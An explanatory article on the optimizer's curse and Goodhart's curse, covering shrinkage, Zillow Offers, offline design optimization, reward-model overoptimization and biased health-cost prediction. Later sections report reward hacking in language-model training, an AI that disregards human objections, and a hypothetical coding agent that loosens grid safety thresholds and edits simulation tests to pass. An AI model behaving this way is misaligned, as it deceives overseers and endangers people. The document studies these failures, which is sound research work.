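Disappointment is arguably harmless. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that regret depends only on which option the decision maker picks, not on its estimate. In the example with 100 actions, the action with the highest forecast is still the best choice, because correcting for the curse would halve every forecast without changing their order. That action is worth 1.8, much more than the average action, which is worth 0.

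This defence works if all the forecasts are equally reliable and the decision maker has to choose one of the actions. It fails when doing nothing is also an option. Suppose each of the 100 actions costs 2.5 to carry out. The winner's forecast of 3.5 implies a profit of 1, but its true value of 1.8 means a loss of 0.7. Someone who believes the forecasts will go ahead about 98 times in 100 and lose money on average. Someone who halves them first will go ahead only when the top forecast is above 5, which happens about twice in 100. The car lender in the earlier example could also refuse any applicant, and it lost money on the 50 people whose risk its model understated.

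It also fails when some forecasts are more reliable than others. Suppose a company has 10 familiar actions, whose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 100 unfamiliar ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. True values in both groups are standard normal, as before.

| Group | Highest forecast | True value of that action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 familiar actions | 1.7 | 1.4 |
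| 100 unfamiliar actions | 7.9 | 0.8 |

An optimizer comparing raw forecasts will almost always pick an unfamiliar action. The forecast for its choice is 7.9, but the actual result is 0.8. Considering only familiar actions would have yielded 1.4.

The actions with less reliable forecasts can also be worse on average. Arbital describes five actions worth $10 each, with forecast errors of about $2, and five that each lose $20, with forecast errors of about $100. Picking the action with the highest forecast means picking a losing one about nine times in ten.

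### Shrinking the forecasts

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each forecast as evidence about an action's value and combine it with a *prior*, which is what one would expect of such an action before seeing the forecast. When everything is normally distributed, the adjusted forecast is

m + (V − m) × s² / (s² + e²),

where m is the average true value of actions of this kind, s is the standard deviation of their true values, and e is the standard deviation of the forecast errors. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls every forecast towards the average, and pulls the unreliable ones furthest.

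The multiplier is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for the familiar actions and 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1 for the unfamiliar ones. The top forecasts of 1.7 and 7.9 become 1.4 and 0.8, which is what those actions are actually worth. An optimizer that picks the highest adjusted forecast chooses a familiar action about 86% of the time. The rest of the time, it picks an unfamiliar action whose forecast is still the highest after being reduced to a tenth. On average, it does very slightly better than if it considered only the familiar actions.

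If the prior and the assumed error sizes are right, the adjusted forecast equals the average true value of all actions with that forecast. The action with the highest adjusted forecast will then, on average, turn out as good as forecast, however many actions the optimizer compares.

Hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate the prior from the whole set of forecasts. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this method, as did a similar article published a year later. In the example with 100 actions, the forecasts have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 2. If the company knows that errors account for 1 of that, the other 1 must come from real differences between the actions, and the right multiplier is 1/2.

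But a company that underestimates its errors will shrink its forecasts too little. If it thinks the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, it attributes only 0.25 of the variance to error and 1.75 to real differences. It then cuts the top forecast from 3.5 to 3.1, although the action is worth 1.8. The mistake can also change which action the company chooses. If the company with two groups thinks the errors on unfamiliar actions have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 3, it cuts their top forecast to 1.6 and usually picks an unfamiliar action over a familiar one at 1.4.

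Arbital's article argues that a wide enough search will find flaws in the prior and the error estimates as well as in the forecasts. If the company estimates reliability separately for hundreds of groups of actions, the chosen action will tend to come from a group whose reliability it has overestimated.

Shrinking towards the wrong average can even create an error. Suppose half of all refugees find work, but only 20% of farm workers would find work in one city, which has taken in hardly any of them. With so little data, the model pulls its forecast for farm workers there towards the overall average, to 45%. Another city has plenty of data and an accurate forecast of 40%. The optimizer sends farm workers to the first city because its forecast is 5 percentage points higher, but their employment rate ends up 20 points lower than it would have been in the second. If the prior were right, such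 errors would cancel out on average across all cities with little data, but they won't if caseworkers had avoided those cities because refugees did badly there.

Most machine-learning models shrink their predictions to avoid overfitting, so this situation isn't rare. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example using ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large coefficients. The bias from the penalty was small on past cases but could become arbitrarily large on the cases that a new policy selected. Even if the model was accurate, well calibrated, and fitted to data from randomly assigned decisions, the predicted improvement could still be false.

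### Zillow Offers

From 2018 to 2021, the US property website Zillow ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought homes directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them. It relied on algorithms to value the homes. In February 2021, it began using its automated valuation, the Zestimate, as an initial offer in some markets.

Owners can turn down an offer that is too low and will gladly accept one that is too high. Their decisions therefore affected Zillow's purchases much as if the company had simply bought the homes with the highest forecasts.

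Suppose that Zillow's valuations are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of $15,000, and that owners know what their homes are worth and would give up $15,000 for a quick, certain sale. If Zillow offers its valuation minus $15,000, it expects to make $15,000 on each home before costs. But owners accept only if the valuation is at least as high as the home's true value, which happens half the time. On the homes Zillow buys, its valuations are too high by about $12,000 on average, so it makes only about $3,000 per home. An accepted offer is evidence that the valuation was too high, and a careful buyer has to allow for that before making the offer.

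On November 2, 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-flipping business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. The business lost about $880 million over the year, and The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business* (2022) put the average loss at about $25,000 per home sold, before interest.

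Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". In a letter to shareholders quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company said its forecasts had been both too high and too low. It said its profit per home had swung by about 12 percentage points, from a gain in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth.

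Selection by owners can't explain that swing by itself. Owners could refuse low offers in the spring too, yet Zillow made almost 6% per home in the second quarter, when it was aiming to stay within 2% of breaking even. Its chief operating officer said at the time that a good part of the gain came from rising prices. A slowdown in price growth would have reversed that. In a RealTrends (2021) column, an analyst who had expected price growth to cool argued that the rate of growth matters most to anyone buying homes for a return. Selection lowers profits in any market, so it probably left Zillow with a smaller margin to absorb losses when the market turned.

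Shareholders who sued Zillow gave another explanation. According to their complaint, as summarized by a federal court in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), Zillow was aiming to buy 5,000 homes a month by 2024 but missed its purchase targets in early 2021 because its model underestimated how fast prices were rising. Under a programme called Project Ketchup, managers allegedly raised the offers recommended by the algorithm and pricing analysts by an average of between 4% and 8%. A later order in the case, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), gives the increase as up to 7% and adds that purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow also allegedly cut contractors' pay, and many then turned down work, which left it with a backlog of unrenovated homes as the market slowed.

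The court described these allegations without ruling on whether they were true. In October 2026, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*).

If the allegations are right, the managers' increases could account for most of the loss. In the example above, suppose the homes are worth $300,000 and Zillow raises every offer by 6%, or $18,000. About 88% of owners now accept, up from 50%, and Zillow loses about $6,000 per home. The selection effect is weaker than before, because Zillow now also buys most of the homes it undervalued. Its valuations are too high by only about $3,000 on the homes it buys, and the rest of the overpayment comes from the $18,000 increase.

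Zillow Offers illustrates well how the winner's curse can arise when a forecast sets a price, but it is poor evidence of how much the curse costs. A direct test would compare Zillow's valuations with later sale prices, both for the homes it bought and for those whose owners turned it down. If selection was the main problem, the valuations should have been too high for the homes it bought and too low for the others.

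### Goodhart's curse

So far, the model has estimated the right quantity with some error, but the objective itself can also be wrong. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Arbital's article gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code. The length of a program may reflect how much work went into it, but it stops doing so when programmers are paid to write more lines.

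Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, combined this law with the optimizer's curse and called the result *Goodhart's curse*. As Arbital sets it out, the argument rests on four premises:

1. People can't state exactly what they value, V, so they give an AI system a proxy, U, which is close to V in most cases but wrong in some.
2. The system picks the plan with the highest U from a very large number of plans.
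3. For some of those plans, U is so far above V that they outrank the plans that are really good.
4. A more capable system searches more plans and so finds more of these errors.

The chosen plan is therefore likely to be one that the proxy U badly overrates, and this gets more likely as the system improves. Searching for high values of U is enough to cause this, even if the system isn't hostile.

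More data can reduce errors in a forecast, but it can't correct a badly defined goal. Arbital illustrates this with an AI system whose developers define human values by a formula about human brains. At first, the system has little data about brains, so it is uncertain what the formula implies and uses people's objections as evidence. Later it scans a brain and calculates that the best outcome under the formula is to give everyone heroin. Because it is no longer uncertain, people's objections give it no reason to stop. Its early caution worked like shrinkage and failed for a similar reason. The system accurately estimated its uncertainty about the formula's result but didn't account for the formula itself being wrong.

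The third premise, that overrated plans outrank good ones, is not always true. Arbital acknowledges that nobody has convincingly set out the exact conditions for the curse, and credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with a counterexample. If U and V are positively correlated and jointly normal, the plan with the highest U still has the highest expected V. In the earlier table, the winner's true value also keeps rising as the number of actions grows from 10 to 10,000.

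Rare, large errors change this. If one forecast in 1,000 is also off by 20, equally often too high and too low, the forecasts are still unbiased. But the winner's true value now rises from 1.1 with 10 actions to 1.7 with 100, then falls to 1.4 with 1,000 and 0.8 with 10,000. A small search rarely includes a large overestimate, while a search of 10,000 actions almost always does, and picks it. (A far larger search would include so many errors of the same size that it could pick a good action from among them, but that wouldn't help if the errors varied widely in size.) The harm from a wider search therefore depends on the worst errors, which may barely affect a measure of average accuracy.

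Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the second premise, that a capable agent picks the highest-scoring of all the plans it could consider. He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One cares only about how highly she would rate his behaviour, so as he gets cleverer, he has every reason to look for ways to impress her without working hard. The other cares about working hard, and has no use for a plan that only fools his mother or himself. An agent like the second child can still misjudge its plans, but it doesn't look for plans it will misjudge. If it can foresee that a way of searching will turn up plans that exploit its own errors, it will avoid searching that way, because those plans wouldn't get it what it wants.

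Turner accepts that no agent can escape the optimizer's curse completely, but argues that it is mild for an agent that considers only a few sensible plans. In the standard example, choosing among three actions instead of 10,000 reduces the overestimate of the chosen action's value from 2.7 to 0.6, but also reduces its true value from 2.7 to 0.6. A short list is therefore enough only if the plans on it are already good, as they often are when an experienced person draws it up.

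Other researchers replied that choosing from a short list is still selection, and that people who consider few plans still fall for scams and join cults. Turner answered that in most such cases someone else is trying to deceive them. The critics also asked how to train an agent to care about hard work itself rather than about being rated highly for it. Turner pointed out that some people do care about hard work itself, so it must be possible, but acknowledged not knowing how to do it perfectly.

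Turner's argument is about how to build agents, and it is little reassurance about a predictor with an optimizer attached. Google's cooling software, for example, is designed to pick the settings with the best forecast, so the premise that Turner rejects is true of it.

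## Searching where the model has no data

A search over thousands of loan terms or protein sequences soon reaches actions unlike any in the training data. Forecast errors on familiar actions are mostly noise, but errors on unfamiliar ones can be much larger than tests on past data would suggest. Similar actions also tend to have similar errors, so a search that keeps moving towards better predicted outcomes can go through a long series of actions whose forecasts are all too favourable for the same reason.

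Suppose x bags of fertilizer per hectare add 10x − x² to a farm's profit, in hundreds of dollars. The farm has only used between 0 and 3 bags. With plenty of records spread evenly over that range, the least-squares line through them is 7x + 1.5.

| Bags per hectare | True gain | Forecast gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 21.0 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 36.5 |
| 7 | 21.0 | 50.5 |
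| 10 | 0 | 71.5 |

On the farm's records, the line is typically off by about 0.7 and never by more than 1.5. But an optimizer that can choose up to 10 bags will choose 10, where the forecast is 71.5 and the true gain is zero. More records from the same range wouldn't change the line. Shrinking the forecasts, the remedy for the optimizer's curse, would only lower 71.5 to about 71, because it relies on an error size estimated from those same records. Still, choosing an amount outside the data isn't always a mistake, since the best amount, 5 bags, is also outside the range the farm has tried.

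### Fit, climb, test

Engineers who look for the best design using only a fixed set of past measurements call the task *offline model-based optimization*. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Fit a *surrogate*, a model that stands in for the real measurement, by minimizing its average squared error on past designs.
2. Climb the surrogate. Start from a design x and repeatedly replace it with x + η∇f(x), where f is the surrogate, ∇f(x) is the direction in which its forecast rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step.
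3. After a fixed number of steps, build the final design and test it.

On the farm, the forecast rises by 7 for every extra bag, so with η = 0.1 each step adds 0.7 bags. A search that starts at 3 bags reaches 10 in ten steps. Following the gradient leads straight to an overrated design, which a random search would find only by luck, because the gradient points towards higher forecasts whether they come from a better design or a growing error.

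A farmer would notice that an order for 10 bags is outside the range of the data. It is much harder to notice that a design with hundreds of parts is unlike those in the data, because each part can look ordinary even when the combination is new. For example, there are about 2.58 × 10¹²⁰ possible DNA sequences of 200 bases, so any dataset covers almost none of them.

A model can be accurate on average and still not reveal where the best option is. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs by Eric Balkanski and Yaron Singer about functions that are easy to learn, meaning that a modest number of samples is enough to predict most values well. One family consists of convex (bowl-shaped) functions with values between 0 and 1. Anyone who knows such a function can find its minimum quickly, but no algorithm that works from a reasonable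 number of samples can guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum. The samples almost never reveal the details that determine where the minimum is, and those details barely matter for predicting the function elsewhere.

Those functions were built to be worst cases. For several standard problems, Qian and colleagues prove that it is enough for a model to be accurate along the path the optimizer takes. But that path depends on the fitted model, and past data may be far from it. Their method uses past designs to construct plausible paths of improvement and trains on those. It had the best average rank of 25 methods on five benchmark tasks.

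### A DNA design run

Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory DNA Sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning*, designed short stretches of DNA that control how strongly a cell expresses a gene. They trained one model, the *oracle*, on all their measurements and used it in place of laboratory tests. They trained a second model, the *surrogate*, on a random half of the data, without the top 5% of sequences, to imitate a project that has yet to find very good designs. They then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to train a third model to generate new sequences that the surrogate scored highly.

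In a run on yeast DNA, the surrogate's and the oracle's scores both rose steadily at first. Around iteration 80, the surrogate's score for the best sequences jumped and then kept rising, while the oracle's score spiked briefly and then declined. Yang and colleagues conclude that the search had found a point where the surrogate's score was spuriously high and kept going in that direction.

This was a single run, and the oracle is itself a model that makes errors. Other results from Yang and colleagues were more encouraging. For one line of human cells, the best designs found with the surrogate alone had an oracle score of about 0.75, on a scale where 90% of the measured sequences score below 0.45. Searches guided by the oracle reached about 0.93, though that score overstates their quality because the same model guided the search and scored the results. Plain gradient ascent also produced good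 designs, although Yang and colleagues had expected it to find bad ones that the surrogate scored highly. This kind of search therefore risks exploiting the surrogate's errors, but it doesn't always do so.

### Reward models as surrogates

Much of the training of AI assistants has the same structure. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a *reward model* to give the preferred response a higher score. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

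1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores, so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The reward model is a predictor of human preference, and the training searches for whatever it rates most highly.

If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may give higher scores for length itself, even when answers are far longer than any that people judged. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book course lists examples of such failures, including wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful and repeated rare words that happen to score well. It also describes a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this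 pattern to optimization that pushes the model being trained toward kinds of responses for which the reward model had little training data.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels. They then optimized responses against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They optimized either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimization against the proxy continued.

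They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the new distribution of responses and the original one. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so keeping the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of 5.9. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

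Here α describes the early improvement and β describes how quickly it turns into a loss. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the language model five times larger hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. Normally distributed noise alone would slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

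Skipping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on preference data. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods' results, with quality measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the responses. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

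### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one and tested it on newer models. Their rule has two main quantities. M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. K is the KL budget, the average distance that the optimized distribution of responses may move from the original. The achievable gain grows roughly as

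√min(log M, K).

More precisely, if gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain over the original model is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A larger p means that comparisons made for one prompt tell you more about others.

The formula comes from a selection problem. For large m, the best of m independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 log m) above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of those are relevant to a new prompt, so the data can at most identify the best of 2pM. A KL budget of K allows about as much selection as choosing the best of e^K responses, so the smaller of 2pM and e^K sets the limit.

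K should therefore grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while any optimization beyond this budget is not guided by information about quality. The table assumes, for illustration, that p is 1%.

| Comparisons (M) | KL budget, log(pM) | Equivalent best-of-n | Limit on gain, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 26 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 6.9 | about 2,700 | 3.7 |
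| 10 million | 11.5 | about 270,000 | 4.8 |

The first hundredfold increase in data raises the limit by 1.6σ and the next by only 1.1σ. In practice nobody knows p, so the rule determines how quickly to raise the budget as data accumulates, but not its starting value.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold score at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

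The square root itself is less certain. A curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and fit slightly better than √log M when the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels. With accurate labels, √log M fit the two larger proxies better. With either curve, gains grow very slowly with data. The rule held even though real gold scores were somewhat skewed rather than normally distributed.

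The formula levels off once K is large, but Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall. The proof that the limit is attainable uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected quality given the comparisons. If the comparisons provide no information about a response, it gets an average score. The farm's line would have behaved the same way if it had forecast an average gain for 10 bags, and then no search could have exploited it. Trained neural networks are not guaranteed to do this, so exceeding the budget can do harm as well as waste effort.

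The search in the experiment was also easier than many real ones. All the candidate responses came from the original language model, so they were unlikely to include any it would almost never write. Reinforcement learning can make such responses common. The researchers also found each peak from gold scores, which a developer can't do without new human judgments. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and full training of the language model to future work.

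### Penalties and distance limits

A common remedy is to penalize uncertainty by having the optimizer maximize the forecast minus some multiple of its estimated error. The error estimate then has to be good where data are missing. *Gaussian processes*, a type of statistical model, give principled estimates, but Kim and colleagues note that their computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points. For larger datasets, engineers often train several neural networks and treat their disagreement as uncertainty, which is less reliable. On the farm, twenty straight lines fitted to different samples of the records would all forecast a gain of about 71 for 10 bags, because they all make the same mistake of assuming a straight line.

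The size of the penalty is also a problem. Suppose the farm subtracts c(x − 3)² from the forecast for any amount x above 3 bags. The optimizer then picks 3 + 7/(2c) bags.

| Penalty strength (c) | Bags chosen | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.75 | 5 | 25.0 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 22.8 |

The farm can't tell from records of 0 to 3 bags which strength is right. It loses 2.2 by being too cautious and 25 by being too bold, which is a good reason to lean towards caution here. But caution still leads to a loss whenever the best action is outside the data.

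*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) builds the penalty into the surrogate. During training, the program starts from known designs and searches for ones that the current surrogate rates higher, then lowers the forecasts for the designs it reaches. Under several assumptions, the trained surrogate's forecasts are no higher than the true values for designs the optimizer encounters. A search that runs longer than the one used in training, or uses a different method, can reach designs whose forecasts were not lowered.

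Language-model developers usually limit distance instead. They maximize

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the original model),

where β is now the strength of the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the protection depends on how common extreme errors are in the reward. If errors are *light-tailed*, meaning that large ones become rare very quickly, loosening the penalty can lead to genuinely better responses. If they are *heavy-tailed*, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

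Suppose the original model writes a certain useless response once in a million times, and training raises that to once in 100. The trained model's KL divergence from the original is only about 0.08. If the reward model overrates the response by 1,000 points, the average reward rises by about 10. If the errors were normally distributed instead, a one-in-a-million error would be about 4.8 standard deviations, so the same change would add only about 0.05 standard deviations to the average reward. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails, but warned that future sources of reward may not be.

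The evidence that the penalty improves results is also mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so using it had the same effect on the score as stopping the training early. They caution that this may depend on their training settings.

In design work, staying close to the data can also keep proposals varied. A search that maximizes the forecast alone tends to propose many copies of one design, which wastes laboratory work if that design turns out to be overrated. In *Diversity By Design*, Yao, Gee and Bastani (2025) reward proposals whose distribution resembles that of good past designs. They also train a second network to recognize unfamiliar designs and limit how unfamiliar the proposals may be on average. The best design found may be slightly worse as a result. Because the KL penalty and the limit on unfamiliarity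 both apply to averages, a few very strange designs can still get through.

### Planning for the worst case

*Robust optimization* replaces the single forecast with an *uncertainty set*, a range of possibilities the decision maker wants protection against. It then chooses the action with the best worst-case result in that set. A larger set gives more protection but leads to more cautious and usually more expensive decisions.

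*From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) shows how to choose actions from data with no more caution than necessary. It requires the probability that the chosen action costs more than predicted to shrink roughly like e^(−rT), where T is the number of past observations and the decision maker sets r. With r = 0.01 and 500 observations, that probability is about 0.7%. The least cautious method that meets this requirement is to consider every probability distribution within a KL divergence of r from the observed frequencies, and to score each action by its highest average cost under any of them. For small r, this raises the predicted cost by an amount proportional to √r times the standard deviation of the observed costs.

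This guarantee applies to the action the optimizer chose, which many guarantees don't, so it still holds when the optimizer searches over more actions. But it assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the cost of every action is known in every scenario. A newsvendor meets the second assumption because they can calculate the cost of any order once demand is known. The farm doesn't know the gain from 10 bags in any weather, so being cautious about how often wet and dry years occur won't correct its error about the fertilizer.

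### Conformal calibration

*Conformal prediction* sets the size of an uncertainty range by checking a model on cases held back from training. With 99 such cases, the range extends above and below each new forecast by the 90th smallest error. It contains the true value at least 90% of the time, whatever the model. The proof requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the held-back ones, meaning that any of the 100 cases was equally likely to be the new one.

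Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, use such ranges as the uncertainty sets in robust optimization, with an online grocer's stock as their main example. They show that the same gain in reliability requires widening the range more where errors of the relevant size are rare. If errors are normally distributed, going from 90% to 91% coverage widens the range by 3%, and going from 98% to 99% widens it by 11%.

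Searching over order sizes doesn't break this coverage guarantee if order size doesn't affect demand. The guarantee would break if the software also picked a product to promote because its demand forecast was high, since that product would no longer be a typical case. Coverage is also an average over all days, so if one day in ten is a holiday, a 90% range could contain the actual demand on about 94% of ordinary days and only 50% of holidays.

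In design problems, the optimizer always picks the case. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this *feedback covariate shift*: the model's training data determine which new designs it will have to predict, while the relation between a design and its quality stays the same. They restore the guarantee by giving each case a weight equal to

(how likely the search is to propose it) / (how likely it was to appear in the training data).

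The calculation requires both probabilities, and it fails for designs that could never have appeared in the training data. The ranges become useless long before that point. If the 99 held-back cases have an average weight of 1, a new design with a weight above 11 carries more than 10% of the total weight. Its 90% range then includes every possible value, which satisfies the guarantee but provides no information about the design.

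In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out that trying several search methods and picking the most ambitious one whose ranges still look safe voids the guarantee, because it favours methods whose risk the data happen to understate. They instead start with a policy already known to be safe and a new one optimized for performance, and limit how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one. With a limit of 20 times, if a lender's safe policy makes an offer once in 1,000 applications, the new policy can make it at most once in 50.

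The method sets the limit by reweighting the safe policy's record to estimate the risk under the new policy. It starts with a strict limit and loosens it only while the estimated risk, plus a margin for error, stays below the level the user has chosen. The average loss in use then stays below that level too, even with finite data. In experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate limits sometimes improved the results because the search wasted fewer evaluations on designs that violated the constraints.

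The guarantee assumes that the environment doesn't change, that losses are bounded, that the calibration is stable (replacing one case has little effect on it), and that the software can compute the probability of an action under both policies. It controls only the average loss, so rare severe losses can still occur. The new policy can never take an action that the safe policy never takes, however good that action might be. Revising a policy until it passes on the same calibration data would reintroduce the selection problem.

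### Testing where the search leads

The most direct remedy is to try the actions the optimizer recommends and retrain on the results. A trial of 10 bags on one small plot would show the farm that its line is wrong, which another thousand records from 0 to 3 bags would not. Kim and colleagues describe how online methods, unlike cautious offline ones, choose tests that are both promising and uncertain, because the model can learn from a surprising result.

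For language models, this means asking people to compare the new model's responses and then training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers split the same total distance d into k equal rounds, with fresh comparisons before each one, the final gold score rises by

βd log k.

Four rounds add 1.4βd and sixteen add 2.8βd, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. These figures come from a calculation, not an experiment. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and it must fail for very short rounds. Adding rounds also doesn't change the part of the shortfall due to ordinary noise.

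New data can correct errors that no penalty or calibration would reveal, but someone bears the loss when a test fails. A bad protein wastes some laboratory time, and a bad plot of wheat loses a small part of one harvest. A lender that wants to know whether a seven-year loan at 140% of a car's value is profitable has to make a number of those loans, and may wait years for the answer. The lender can limit its losses by making only a few at first, but an optimizer that offers the same loan to every applicant will have made thousands before the first results arrive.

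## Optimizing for the wrong objective

Perfect forecasts, even for actions nobody has tried, don't guarantee that a system will do what its owner wants. With such forecasts, a search through unfamiliar designs finds the ones that really do score highest on the objective, but the objective may not measure what the owner wants.

An objective can be wrong in three ways, and a delivery company's route planner could have all three faults. First, its model may predict the wrong variable. It may forecast when the van reaches the address, while customers care about when they receive the parcel. Second, the objective may omit a value, for example by counting minutes and fuel but not how tired the drivers get. Third, it may lack a constraint that nobody had needed to write down. Experienced drivers may always have avoided the street beside the primary school at three o'clock, but the software sends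 vans past the school gates because it was never given that rule. The last two faults need different repairs. Tiredness belongs in the objective with a weight, because the company would accept slightly more of it for much faster deliveries, while the school street needs a rule that no saving can override.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more alarming, hypothetical example of an unwritten constraint. A coding agent maintains the software for a power grid, and its objective rewards few outages and good results on simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The reward models used to train AI assistants can have similar faults because they compress truthfulness,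 tone and safety into one score. Wang and colleagues point out that a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same.

### A health score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who should get them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital. The product used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

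The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. Black and White patients with the same score had similar later costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

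The health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination. Whatever the cause, an accurate forecast of cost would therefore understate the needs of Black patients.

To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the White and Black patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores. "Avoidable" costs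 are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The share was still below the simulation's 46.5%, but the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no model can know in advance.

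Doctors had the final say on enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health, 26.9%.

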